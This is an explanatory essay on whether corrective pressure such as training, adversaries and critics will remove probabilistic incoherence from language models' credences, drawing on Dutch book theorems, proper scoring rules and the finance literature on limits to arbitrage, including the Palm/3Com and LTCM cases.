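# Why optimization pressure may fail to remove incoherence from AI beliefs

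## Why corrective pressure is expected to make beliefs coherent

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are language models with further training. People now ask them for the probability of events such as a storm next week or a fall in a share price. Probabilities constrain one another. If rain tomorrow has a 60% chance, a dry day cannot also have a 60% chance. Language models nonetheless produce contradictory pairs of answers like this, and many arguments about AI assume that the problem will fade because training penalizes mistakes, opponents look for mistakes to exploit, reviewers point mistakes out, and contradictions are among the most obvious mistakes.

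Economists have expected much the same of markets. A wrong price is a chance to make money, so traders should find it and trade until it is corrected. The theory of limits to arbitrage explains why they often don't (arbitrage is trade that profits from inconsistent prices). Whether its explanations also apply to AI models is a fairly concrete question, because a theorem from 1931 gives an exact sense in which probabilities are prices.

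### Credences as prices

A model's credence in a claim is the probability it gives for that claim, or the one implied by its other answers. A set of credences is coherent if a single probability distribution fits all of them, and incoherent otherwise.

If a model gives 0.6 to both "rain" and "no rain" and must bet at those probabilities, a trader can profit from it whether or not it rains. The model has to buy or sell, for 60 cents each, a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains and a ticket that pays a dollar if it doesn't. The trader sells the model half a ticket of each kind for 60 cents in total. Exactly one of the half-tickets pays out, and it pays 50 cents, so the trader keeps 10 cents on a total stake of one dollar. If the model had given 0.4 to both, the trader would have bought the half-tickets for 40 cents and collected 50.

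A Dutch book is a set of bets like this one, made at a person's own stated probabilities, that makes that person lose whatever happens. The trader can construct one from the contradiction between the two numbers alone, without any opinion about the weather.

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, argue that a model trained only to predict text may have no beliefs for the trader to bet against, even if its internal states represent the world. A false belief is always defective, but a state that serves to predict text is defective only when it predicts badly, and a false but simple picture of the world might predict well. In their view, further training that rewards truthful answers could turn such states into beliefs, and the norms of coherence would then apply. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) instead treats coherence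 as a property of a model's responses, whatever lies behind them, and the betting argument requires only this weaker notion of coherence.

### De Finetti's theorem

Bruno de Finetti showed that a trader can make a Dutch book, a combination of bets that guarantees a gain, against every incoherent set of credences and against no coherent one. Maggis (2023), in *The birth of (a robust) Arbitrage Theory in de Finetti’s early contributions*, reconstructs the 1931 argument in modern notation. A bookmaker quotes a price for each event and must accept any bet at those prices, in either direction. De Finetti required both directions because a single bet may reveal only how much a person likes or fears risk. No combination of bets guarantees a gain against the bookmaker if and only if the prices obey the rules of probability: no price is below zero, an event that is certain has a price of 1, and when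 two events cannot both happen, the price of "one or the other" is the sum of their separate prices.

One half of the proof gives the trades that guarantee the trader a profit when prices are incoherent. If the bookmaker sells a ticket on a certain event for 0.9, the trader buys it and collects 1. If a price is negative, the bookmaker pays the trader to take the ticket, and the trader accepts. Suppose A and B can't both happen, and the price of "A or B" is higher than the prices of A and B together. The trader then sells the combined ticket and buys the two separate ones. If the combined ticket is cheaper, the trader does the reverse. In both cases the payouts cancel in every outcome, and the trader keeps the difference in price.

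The other half shows that nobody can guarantee a profit against a coherent bookmaker. When the prices come from a probability distribution, every bet has an average gain of zero under that distribution, and so does any combination of bets. A combination that gained at least a cent in every outcome would have an average gain of at least a cent, so no such combination exists. Philosophers writing in English often treat this half as a separate theorem, the converse Dutch book theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* credits it to Kemeny and Lehman, who proved it independently in 1955.

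As Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality*, because the absence of a Dutch book is both necessary and sufficient for probabilistic consistency, a model that passes this test has passed every test of consistency that its answers allow. Checking only pairs such as "rain" and "no rain" can miss errors. A model whose pairs all add up to 1 might still give 0.5 to rain in Boston, 0.3 to rain in both Boston and New York, and 0.3 to rain in Boston but not New York, although the last two should add up to the first. Searching for a Dutch book across all the answers would catch this, and it requires no record of what the weather turned out to be.

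The theorem shows that incoherence creates an opportunity for exploitation, but whether anyone takes it is an empirical question. De Finetti wrote that the incoherent bookmaker is sure to lose "as far as his opponent will be able to exploit his mistake", in Maggis's translation. The loss is sure only if someone places the bets and settles them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, an incoherent person can decline to bet, may never meet a clever bookie, or may meet one who takes the wrong side and hands over a sure gain. Finding the right set of bets may also require very complicated logic.

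### Measuring a contradiction

Some contradictions are worse than others. A model that answers 0.51 and 0.51 is closer to coherence than one that answers 0.6 and 0.6, and the size of the trader's gain gives a natural scale. Andrews and Sarkar define the arbitrage profit as the largest gain that a trader can guarantee per unit of total stake. Write pᵢ for the model's credence in event i and bᵢ for the trader's stake on it, negative for a bet against. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it does not. Then:

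arbitrage profit = max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], subject to Σᵢ|bᵢ| ≤ 1

The inner minimum is the trader's payoff in the worst outcome, and the trader picks the bets that maximize it. Without the cap on total stakes, doubling every bet would double the profit, so any contradiction would allow unlimited profit. A computer can solve the problem quickly as a linear program (a standard kind of optimization in which the objective and constraints are weighted sums of the variables). In the rain example, the trader's best guaranteed profit is 0.1.

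The arbitrage profit also equals the distance from the model's credences to the nearest coherent set, a quantity defined without reference to betting. The distance between two sets of credences here is the largest difference between any pair of corresponding credences. In the rain example, the nearest coherent set is 0.5 and 0.5, and each of the model's credences differs from it by 0.1.

A trader's guaranteed profit can't exceed the distance from the model's prices to the nearest coherent set. If the true chances were 0.5 and 0.5, each of the model's prices would be 0.1 too high, so a trader with one unit to stake could make at most 0.1 on average, and a guaranteed gain can't be larger than the average gain. The same reasoning works for any coherent set, and the nearest one gives the tightest limit. The minimax theorem of game theory shows that a trader can reach this limit. It applies to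 a game in which the trader picks bets and an opponent picks a probability distribution over the outcomes. If the opponent moves first, the trader puts the whole stake on the event with the largest gap between price and probability, so the opponent picks the distribution that makes that gap as small as possible. The trader's expected profit is then the distance to the nearest coherent set. If the trader moves first, the result is the guaranteed profit. Because the payoff is linear in each side's choice, the theorem makes the two results equal.

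Andrews and Sarkar tested models on forecasting the next day's return on a share. In one set of answers, the chance of a small fall was 0.4000, the chance of a small rise was 0.3833, and the chance of one or the other was 0.8167, although the first two add up to only 0.7833. A trader who buys a third of a ticket on each of the narrow events and sells a third of a ticket on the wide one gains about 0.011 in every outcome. Raising the two low numbers and lowering the high one by that amount would make them consistent. Averages for the fifteen models in the study ran from about 0.002 to 0.199, so the invented rain example is well within the range of real behavior.

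The arbitrage profit depends on which questions are asked. Adding a question can raise the profit or leave it unchanged, but can never lower it, because the trader can ignore the new ticket. A low profit on a short list of questions is therefore weak evidence that a model's answers are coherent in general. It is also not obvious which answers should be tested together. Andrews suggests giving the model one role, such as a weather forecaster, and testing its answers within that role, because it is unclear whether a model's answers should have to agree when it plays two different characters.

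### Coherent and wrong

A coherent model can be badly mistaken. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%. No trader can make a Dutch book against this forecaster, but anyone who expects a different outcome would gladly bet against them.

Incoherence in a model's answers guarantees that at least one of them is wrong. The true probabilities are coherent, so they are at least as far from the model's answers as the nearest coherent set is. The arbitrage profit is therefore a lower bound on the model's largest error. If a model assigns 0.6 to both a claim and its negation, at least one of those numbers must be wrong by 0.1 or more, even if we can't tell which. Reducing the profit to zero removes this lower bound but doesn't limit how large the errors can be.

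Removing a contradiction can even make beliefs less accurate. The model could escape the trader by moving to 0.5 and 0.5, but moving to 0.95 and 0.05 would work equally well. In a desert, where it hardly ever rains, the contradictory 0.6 for rain was much closer to the truth than the coherent 0.95. Andrews makes the same point about rational behavior in general: a model might satisfy every axiom and still have terrible beliefs and terrible goals. Systematic error, the kind that does not average out over repeated attempts, therefore includes contradictions and also many errors that no check for contradictions will find.

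### Why traders should remove wrong prices

A central theorem in finance is closely related to de Finetti's. Roughly, market prices allow no arbitrage exactly when some probability distribution makes each asset's price equal to its average payoff, adjusted for interest. The usual version is a little stricter than coherence, as Maggis explains, because it also rules out trades that never lose and sometimes win. For example, a model that gives probability 0 to rain and 1 to no rain is coherent, but a trader could take tickets from it for free that pay out if it rains. Economists add to this theorem the behavioral claim that if an arbitrage opportunity did appear, rational investors would quickly exploit it and bring prices back into line.

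Milton Friedman gave the classic argument for the claim in 1953, in a discussion of currency speculation. Some people feared that speculators make prices less stable. Friedman replied that this is "largely equivalent to saying that speculators lose money" (quoted in Stein, 1987, *Informational Externalities and Welfare-Reducing Speculation*). To push a price away from its proper level, a speculator has to sell when it is low and buy when it is high, which loses money. Speculators who make money buy when the price is low, which raises it, and sell when it is high, which lowers it.

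*Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1989) disputes this argument. It identifies two mechanisms in the argument and in a similar one that Eugene Fama made in 1965. In the first, well-informed traders bet against mistaken ones, which drives the price toward its proper value. In the second, the mistaken traders lose money to the well-informed ones and eventually drop out of the market. Both mechanisms have rough counterparts in AI, since a developer can adjust a model that makes errors, or drop it and keep a better one.

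Friedman's argument covers more than Dutch books. A speculator who buys a currency because it seems cheap has to judge what it is worth and may be wrong, while someone who trades on a contradiction between two prices only has to know that the prices are inconsistent. So if traders reliably remove any mispricing, they should remove contradictions. By similar reasoning, incoherence looks like the easiest of a model's faults to correct.

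Counterexamples to the argument appeared fairly early. Stein mentions a number of them and adds another, in which every trader is rational. Some traders know about temporary disturbances to a commodity's supply, and newcomers arrive who know something about lasting ones. The newcomers' trades can make the price harder for the first group to interpret, and adding speculators can make prices less stable.

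Obvious contradictions between prices have also persisted. *Limits of Arbitrage* (Gromb and Vayanos, 2010) describes the case of Palm, a maker of handheld computers whose parent company, 3Com, sold a small part of it to the public in March 2000. 3Com had announced that its shareholders would later receive 1.525 Palm shares for each 3Com share, so a 3Com share had to be worth at least 1.525 Palm shares. Palm closed its first day at $95.06, which meant a 3Com share should have been worth at least about $145, but it closed at $81.81. Together, the two prices valued the rest of 3Com's business at minus $22 billion. The contradiction lasted about two months, even though anyone could find it by doing one multiplication with public figures. Gromb and Vayanos attribute failures like this to obstacles that arbitrageurs face, including risk, the expense of betting against a share, and limits on how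 much they can borrow or raise.

### Who corrects a model

A person, a program or a procedure can correct an AI model, much as an arbitrageur corrects prices in a market. Corrective pressure is anything the corrector does that penalizes the model's errors and so tends to change them. Three kinds of corrector come up most often.

Training adjusts a model according to a score called the training signal. In the first stage, the score reflects how well the model predicts text. Hofweber and colleagues describe a common later stage in which people rate the model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training adjusts the first model to earn higher ratings.

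An adversary may be a hostile user or a program that developers build to search for weak points, and it gains from finding the model's failures. Andrews cites Chadwick and colleagues (2025) on incoherence in language models that can be exploited directly, through Dutch books and money pumps. A money pump is a sequence of trades that drains value from anyone whose preferences are circular.

A critic examines answers and objects to them without betting against them. Andrews mentions one example, a forecasting system by Alur and colleagues (2025) in which a supervisor program reconciles differing forecasts of the same event. The supervisor runs when the system answers, so it corrects the output without changing the underlying model.

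A training signal can penalize incoherence even when nobody designed it to. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain, and training scores both forecasts by squared error, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. The total penalty is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whether or not it rains. If the model had coherently assigned 0.5 to each, the penalty would be 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. The coherent forecasts score better in either case, which is probably the best reason to think that ordinary training pushes toward coherence.

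However, the pressure weakens as the contradiction shrinks. When both probabilities fall from 0.6 to 0.51, the trader's sure gain falls to a tenth of what it was, and the avoidable part of the squared-error penalty falls to a hundredth, from 0.02 to 0.0002. Training on this penalty therefore puts very little pressure on small contradictions.

### The analogy, pair by pair

If wrong prices attract traders whose trades correct those prices, then exploitable contradictions in a model's beliefs should attract correction that removes them. This analogy depends on five correspondences between markets and models.

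| In a market | In the correction of a model | What the pair has in common |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Credence | A number that can contradict other numbers or miss the truth |
| Trader | Corrector | Whoever or whatever acts on the error |
| Capital | Correction budget | The money, computing time or human attention available for acting on it |
| Holding period | Horizon | The time within which the correction has to pay off |
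| Noise traders | Misleading feedback | A force that pushes the number the wrong way |

Noise traders are investors who act on worthless information as if it gave them an edge. De Long and colleagues show how they can cause losses for better-informed traders. After a trader buys an underpriced share, noise traders may become more pessimistic and push the price lower, and the trader loses money if forced to sell before it recovers. Raters who reward confident wrong answers play a similar role in training a model. If a correction lowers the model's ratings before raising them, a developer with a deadline may well undo it.

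The analogy is weakest in how errors get corrected. When an arbitrageur buys an underpriced share, the purchase itself raises the price, so finding the error, profiting from it and correcting it are all one act. With a model, these are separate steps. A user who catches a chatbot contradicting itself may not report it, and an adversary who finds a contradiction they can exploit has good reason to keep it secret. Someone still has to use the discovery to change the model, and the change has to hold when the next user words the question differently.

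The claim that corrective pressure makes models coherent is therefore a hypothesis. De Finetti proved only its first step, that somebody can make a sure gain from any incoherent set of credences. A corrector must also find the contradiction, have the means and patience to act on it, and change the model's credences in the right direction. If the comparison with markets is good, incoherence should shrink until further correction is not worth the corrector's effort, and some should remain wherever budgets are small, horizons are short or feedback misleads. If contradictions vanished even under those conditions, that would be evidence against the comparison.

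## When incoherence costs the model nothing

There is reason to remove a contradiction only if it leaves somebody worse off. In writing about advanced AI, the usual reason for expecting such harm is the coherence argument. According to this argument, an agent with inconsistent preferences will accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off by its own standards, and because capable systems avoid such losses, they will become coherent. A coherent agent acts as if it maximizes expected utility, meaning that it scores how good each outcome is, weights the scores by probability, and chooses the action with the highest average.

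AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) illustrates the first step with an agent that prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple. The agent will pay a little to swap its apple for a quince, again to swap the quince for a pear, and again to swap the pear for an apple. It then has the apple it started with and less money.

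In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein cites two of the argument's critics, the philosophers Thornley and Bales. The argument's problems begin with its first step.

### Inconsistent preferences without a sure loss

Circular preferences expose an agent to a sure loss, but other departures from expected utility may not. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, which people often cite here, shows that an agent's choices can be described as maximizing expected utility exactly when its preferences satisfy four axioms. The theorem does not cover trades or losses. Showing that violating an axiom leads to a sure loss takes a separate argument for each axiom, and for two of the four that argument is weak or missing.

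Completeness requires that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. Suppose an AI assistant is looking for a flat for a client and can't rank a central flat against a quiet one in the suburbs. Taking ten dollars off the central flat's rent doesn't settle the matter, as it would if the assistant were indifferent, so its preferences are incomplete. If it holds the central flat, it might swap it for the suburban one, then swap that for the central flat at ten dollars more than the original rent, and end up with something worse than it had at the start.

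But the assistant's preferences don't require it to make the second swap. It could instead refuse any option that is worse than one it has already turned down. Following this rule never makes it choose against its preferences, as long as it can foresee the trades and its own choices, and its preferences are transitive (if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z). The rule protects the assistant from the sure loss, but the assistant still doesn't maximize expected utility, because utilities would rank every pair of options and its preferences leave some pairs unranked.

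The other weak case is continuity, which roughly rules out treating any outcome as infinitely bad. An agent that violates it may pay a penny to avoid a disaster whether the chance of it is one in ten or one in a billion. The agent does get the lower risk it paid for, so this isn't a guaranteed loss, even though it looks strange.

De Finetti's theorem shows that any incoherent set of credences exposes its holder to a sure loss, but it places no limits on preferences. The coherence argument is therefore stronger for an AI's beliefs than for its preferences.

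### Losses that nobody inflicts

The second step, that capable systems avoid exploitation, is a prediction about how people will build AI. An exploitable preference, like an incoherent credence, does no harm until someone exploits it, and that person has to know about it and have something to trade. Coherence also protects an agent less than it seems to. Fraudsters can still deceive a perfectly coherent agent, better-informed investors can profit at its expense, and governments can coerce it with threats of force. Checking every preference against every other also uses computing power and engineering time that could go into making the system better at its job.

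The way company boards vote suggests that organizations can remain fairly exploitable despite competition. Three directors who vote by majority can collectively prefer plan X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, even if each director's own ranking is consistent. Boards still vote by majority in markets where bad decisions lose money, presumably because rivals seldom find a way to profit from the cycle, or because voting has advantages that outweigh the risk.

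Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends the weaker conclusion that incoherence creates an incentive to change. Grace was answering a different objection, from the AI researcher Rohin Shah, that any behavior maximizes some utility function. For example, the fruit trader might just enjoy trading in circles. Grace replies that the agent's actual preferences matter. If the trader only wants good fruit and would like to keep its money, it has a reason to change, and its makers have a reason to change it. The incentive could work through the agent itself, the people and procedures that produce agents, or competition between coherent and incoherent agents.

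Grace doesn't know how strongly this force pushes agents toward coherence. Humans are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years, although Grace adds that computers have managed other things much faster than evolution did. According to AI Impacts, the force changes an agent only if the agent can detect the inconsistency, faces a realistic chance of loss large enough to make it a priority, treats the loss as a reason to become coherent, and can alter its own preferences. Similar conditions apply to a developer who might alter the agent instead. AI Impacts says that, for all anyone knows, the force acts "so weakly as to be often irrelevant".

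### Competition among exploiters

Competition among exploiters can prevent incoherence from causing losses. Laibson and Yariv (2007) proved this in *Safety in Markets* for consumers whose preferences change over time and who may misjudge what they will want later. In a competitive market, no such consumer goes through a series of trades that strictly reduces what they own.

In an example from *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium* (Laibson, 2018), a consumer has 3 units to consume today, 2 tomorrow and 1 the day after. Each day, the consumer gives that day full weight and every later day half weight. Today, the consumer therefore weights the two later days equally, but doesn't foresee giving the first of them twice the weight of the second once it arrives.

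A trader without rivals offers to swap a consumer's three-day consumption plan of (3, 2, 1) for (2.91, 1.46, 1.46). The consumer accepts because the new plan spreads consumption evenly over the last two days and is just as good by the consumer's current preferences. The next day, the consumer wants to consume more that day and less the day after, and so accepts 1.84 and 0.92 in place of 1.46 and 1.46. The consumer ends up with (2.91, 1.84, 0.92), which is less than the original plan on every day, and the trader keeps the difference.

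When many traders compete, none of them can keep the difference, because a rival would offer a better deal. The consumer moves from (3, 2, 1) to (3, 1.5, 1.5) and then back to (3, 2, 1). The consumer's preferences are as inconsistent as before, but the consumer has lost nothing that could prompt learning. As Laibson and Yariv point out, the absence of Dutch books can't by itself distinguish these consumers from standard ones.

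*Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* notes that the theorem behind this protection requires the value of one day's consumption not to depend on another's. In an earlier version of *Safety in Markets*, Yariv and Laibson (2004) found that Dutch books become plausible again when trading is costly, though only for people who misjudge their own future behavior. An inconsistent consumer can also do badly without being exploited. In Laibson's example, a consumer who starts with (2.5, 2, 1.5) also ends up with (3, 2, 1) in a competitive market. This is worse than not trading by the consumer's standards on each of the three days, even though no trader has made a profit.

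Laibson also shows why competitors may leave a customer's mistake uncorrected. Suppose a bank account costs $100 a year to run and half of all customers overlook $60 in hidden fees. Competition pushes the advertised price down to $70, where the bank breaks even. Customers who know about the fees avoid them with effort worth $10, so the account costs them the equivalent of $80. A rival that charges $100 with no hidden fees and warns customers about the other bank's fees gains nothing, because customers who heed the warning do better by staying and avoiding the fees.

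These results are about preferences and prices, so they apply to a model's credences only by analogy. They do show that how much an agent could lose is a poor predictor of how much it will lose.

### Contradictions that text prediction leaves alone

For a language model, there may be no exploiter at all. Goldstein argues that a model trained to predict text will give exploitable probabilities even if the training goes well. Such a model assigns a probability to each possible next word and then answers with a likely one. Suppose A and B can't both happen, and the model divides its weight among three views of their chances:

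| Weight on the view | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of "A or B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

The model's most likely answer is 30% if a user asks about A and 40% if a user asks about B. For "A or B", the most likely answer is 30%, because two of the views give that figure and their combined weight is 0.6. These three answers are incoherent together, even though each view is coherent. With tickets that pay $100, the model would buy A for $30, buy B for $40 and sell "A or B" for $30, losing $40 whatever happened.

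Someone unsure which of these views is right could average them and answer 21%, 25% and 46%, which is coherent. But training on text rewards the model for predicting what a writer will write next, and a writer who holds one of the three views doesn't write down the average.

Goldstein's title claims more than the argument supports. Goldstein assumes the model remains unsure which answer comes next, and sets aside the further training that chatbots receive. Training that scored the numerical answers against what actually happened could teach a model to put nearly all its probability on the answers 21%, 25% and 46%. But the example shows that a model can become better at predicting text without becoming more coherent.

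### A cost that needs no exploiter

Incoherence is a disadvantage when the credences themselves are scored, even without bets or an opponent. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) proved in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* that for every incoherent set of credences, some coherent set scores better in every possible outcome. Any alternative to a coherent set scores worse than it in at least one outcome.

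The theorem holds for every proper scoring rule. A scoring rule is a penalty for inaccurate forecasts, and it is proper if forecasters expect the smallest penalty when they announce the probability they actually believe. Squared error is proper. For example, a forecaster who believes 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.24 for announcing 0.6 and 0.2425 for announcing 0.65. The plain distance between forecast and outcome is not proper, because the same forecaster expects a penalty of 0.48 for announcing 0.6 and 0.47 for announcing 0.65. Predd and colleagues proved the theorem for penalties that are added up event by event, but *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) describes later proofs that work under much weaker conditions.

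For squared error, also known as the Brier score, the proof is short. Treat the credences as a point q in a space with one dimension for each event. Each possible outcome is a point w, with a 1 for every event that happens and a 0 for every event that doesn't, and the penalty is the squared distance from q to w. The coherent points are the weighted averages of the outcome points, so a straight line between two coherent points contains only coherent points. Let p be the coherent point nearest to q. Then:

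|q − w|² = |q − p|² + |p − w|² + 2(q − p)·(p − w)

The last term can't be negative. If it were, a short step from p toward w would reach a coherent point closer to q than p is, which contradicts the choice of p. So in every outcome, the penalty at q exceeds the penalty at p by at least the squared distance |q − p|².

In the rain example, |q − p|² is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, which is the whole of the avoidable penalty. Goldstein's model could save more. The nearest coherent point to its answers of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 is about (0.167, 0.267, 0.433), and moving there saves about 0.053 in every outcome:

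| Outcome | Penalty for the original answers | Penalty for the nearest coherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| A happens | 1.140 | 1.087 |
| B happens | 0.940 | 0.887 |
| Neither happens | 0.340 | 0.287 |

A learner can move from q to p gradually, since every step along the straight line between them lowers the penalty in every outcome. In *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, Konek credits Julia Staffel with the related result that some small move toward coherence is sure to both make credences more accurate and reduce the losses a Dutch book can cause.

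Ordinary learning may not make an agent's beliefs more coherent. *Approximate Coherentism and Luck* (2021) shows that Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, can leave an incoherent agent less coherent than before, depending on what the agent happens to observe.

### The price of a small contradiction

Removing a small contradiction guarantees only a tiny reduction in loss, because the reduction scales with the square of the contradiction's size. The formulas in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) give the reduction for a claim and its negation. If the two credences add up to 1 + e, the avoidable squared error is e²/2. The logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, but the avoidable loss still shrinks with the square of e. It is roughly e² when the claim is close to even odds and nearly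 three times that when the claim's probability is around 90%.

Other errors usually add far more to a model's penalty than incoherence does. The contradictory share forecasts that Andrews and Sarkar recorded had an expected total penalty of roughly 0.6, and making them coherent would reduce it by about 0.0004. If a model gives a probability of 0.51 to both rain and no rain when the true chance of rain is 0.7, the contradiction adds 0.0002 to its expected penalty, while its ignorance about the weather adds about 0.08, some 400 times as much.

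A developer with a limited budget would sensibly work on the ignorance first and might never get to the contradiction. Automatic training has a similar bias. The usual method, gradient descent, adjusts a model in proportion to the slope of the penalty, and a contradiction contributes less to that slope as it gets smaller. Training also uses random samples of examples, and the resulting noise can easily hide such a small contribution.

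### Which system has to be coherent

Training a model for capability may not make it coherent, even with ample resources. People who want to get ahead study, save money and make contacts. Reconciling their conflicting aims takes a different kind of effort, and some people who devote themselves to it get little else done. Similarly, a language model learns many habits from text, and different contexts bring out different habits. More training could make each habit more effective without making them consistent with one another. This is an argument from analogy, and it concerns conflicting aims more than conflicting credences, but it undercuts the assumption that capability brings coherence.

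The best reply is that long tasks require coherence from whatever carries them out. A software project that runs for weeks will fail if each day's work undoes the previous day's. The process that completes it may include a model, its notes, automated tests and a human supervisor. The aims and working assumptions of that whole process have to stay fairly consistent until the project is finished, but the model on its own might still give contradictory answers.

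Goldstein concedes something similar about conversations. If A and B can't both be true, a model that can read its earlier answers of 30% for A and 40% for B can work out that "A or B" should be 70%. In a new conversation, it might start from different numbers and be just as consistent with those.

This kind of pressure affects only answers that somebody uses together. For example, a delivery company might plan its routes with a model that assigns a probability of 0.6 to both rain and no rain. The plans may go wrong, and someone may trace the fault. But if two strangers ask the same chatbot, one about rain and the other about no rain, each gets 0.6 and has no reason to complain.

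## Limited capital and short horizons

Even when a contradiction does harm someone, the people who could correct it may run out of money or time first. Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, built a theory of markets on this problem. They argued that almost no real arbitrage matches the textbook kind, which requires no capital and carries no risk.

Suppose two exchanges trade the same contract for German government bonds, at 240,000 marks in London and 245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader buys in London, sells in Frankfurt and deposits 6,500 marks with the exchanges. If both prices move to 242,500, the trader gains 5,000 marks. But the Frankfurt price might rise to 250,000 first, and the exchange would then demand another 5,000 marks. A trader without that money may have to close the trade at a loss and miss the eventual profit.

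### Arbitrage with other people's money

Most professional arbitrageurs are specialists who invest other people's money. Their investors can see whether a fund made or lost money but can't judge its trades, so a losing fund looks badly run. Shleifer and Vishny model what happens to prices when investors respond to losses by withdrawing their money.

The model has three dates and one asset. Arbitrageurs know the asset's true value, V. At date 1, noise traders undervalue it by S₁. At date 2, they either recognize its value or undervalue it by a larger amount, S₂. Economists call the chance that their mistake grows "noise trader risk." At date 3, everyone learns the value, so the price equals V.

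There is a single unit of the asset. Noise traders spend V − S on it in total, and its price is whatever they and the arbitrageurs spend together. If arbitrageurs invest D₁ at date 1 and all their remaining capital F₂ at date 2, the prices are:

p₁ = V − S₁ + D₁

p₂ = V − S₂ + F₂

Arbitrageurs hold nothing back at date 2 because the price is certain to rise to V at date 3. The model assumes that they never have enough capital to close the gap by themselves. How much they have at date 2 depends on how their first investment did:

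F₂ = F₁ + a·D₁·(p₂/p₁ − 1)

F₁ is their starting capital, and D₁(p₂/p₁ − 1) is their gain or loss. The number a measures how strongly investors react. If a is 1, capital changes by exactly the gain or loss. If a is 1.2, investors withdraw another 20 cents for every dollar the fund loses.

In Shleifer and Vishny's example, V is 1, S₁ is 0.3, and arbitrageurs invest their entire capital of 0.2. The price at date 1 is therefore 1 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.90. Then the noise traders' mistake grows to 0.4. A lower price shrinks the arbitrageurs' capital, and less capital lowers the price further, so the two have to be worked out together. Putting the capital equation into the price equation gives:

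p₂ = 0.6 + 0.2 + 1.2 × 0.2 × (p₂/0.9 − 1)

The solution is a price of about 0.764 and capital of about 0.164. The asset is now underpriced by 24 cents instead of 10, and anyone who buys it is certain to earn 31% by date 3. Yet the arbitrageurs have 18% less to invest than before, and they sell part of their holding.

The same equations show how much depends on the investors:

| Investors' reaction (a) | Price at date 2 | Arbitrage capital at date 2 | Arbitrageurs' share of the asset |
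|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (they replace every loss) | 0.800 | 0.200 | 25.0% |
| 1 (they neither add nor withdraw) | 0.771 | 0.171 | 22.2% |
| 1.2 | 0.764 | 0.164 | 21.4% |
| 2 | 0.720 | 0.120 | 16.7% |
| 3 | 0.600 | 0 | 0% |

The arbitrageurs start with 22.2% of the asset, so they sell whenever a is above 1. When a is 1.2, withdrawals add little to the remaining pricing error, which comes mostly from the trading loss and too little starting capital. When a is 3, investors withdraw all their money from the funds, and the price is the same as it would be without arbitrageurs.

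Arbitrageurs who see this coming can keep some cash in reserve. A dollar invested at date 1 gains 11 cents if the price recovers at date 2. If the price falls instead, the dollar loses 15 cents. Had the arbitrageur kept those 15 cents in cash and invested them after the fall, they would have grown to 20 cents by date 3. Investing everything at date 1 is therefore best only if the chance of a further fall is no more than a little over 35%. If the chance is 50%, arbitrageurs invest only about 0.174 of their 0.2, and this weaker correction leaves the price at date 1 at 0.874 instead of 0.90, before any loss has occurred.

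Only the noise traders in this model are making a mistake. It is sensible for investors who can't tell bad luck from bad management to withdraw after a loss. The model is also consistent with Friedman's argument, because arbitrageurs make money on average and generally push prices toward their proper values, although they are weakest when prices are furthest from those values. Shleifer and Vishny also accept that investors who respond to past returns can sometimes help correct prices. If prices recovered in stages, the first gains would attract new money and speed up the rest of the recovery.

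Shleifer and Vishny argue that other arbitrageurs are unlikely to step in when the specialists have to sell, because they rarely have the experience or reputation to raise money for an unfamiliar market. Their example is American bank shares in 1990 and 1991. Many funds that specialize in cheap shares bought bank shares as they fell, lost most of their investors' money as prices kept falling, and had to sell. The shares later did very well, but by then many of the funds no longer existed.

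### Hedge funds under pressure

The year after the paper appeared, the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) nearly collapsed. As Fleming and Liu describe in *Near Failure of Long-Term Capital Management*, the fund bet that temporary price differences between similar securities would disappear. Each bet earned little, so the fund borrowed heavily to make the bets larger. It earned 43% in 1995 and 41% in 1996. In August 1998, Russia devalued its currency and stopped payments on its debt. Investors rushed into safer assets, and almost all the price differences that LTCM had bet on widened.

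The fund had $4.8 billion of capital at the start of the year and $2.3 billion at the end of August, according to *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), a report by US financial authorities. It then held more than $125 billion in assets, over 50 times its capital. Its trading partners demanded as much collateral as they could get, and it tried and failed to raise new money. On September 23, fourteen banks and brokerage firms agreed to invest about $3.6 billion for 90% of the fund.

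As in the model, LTCM lost its capital while the mispricing it was betting against got worse. But the pressure came from a somewhat different source, mainly lenders and trading partners. LTCM had also made itself more fragile at the end of 1997 by returning $2.7 billion to its investors without shrinking its bets. Fleming and Liu report that the rescuers had recovered their money by the end of 1999, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the bets were worth holding for an owner who could wait.

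A comparison across funds is more useful than a single failure, which can have many causes. Hombert and Thesmar (2014), in *Overcoming limits of arbitrage*, studied 4,426 yearly records of hedge funds from 1994 to 2007. Some funds let investors leave at short notice, and others made them wait three months or more. After a year in which a fund returned less than short-term government debt, investors withdrew 13.4% of assets from the short-notice funds and 9.6% from those with the longer wait.

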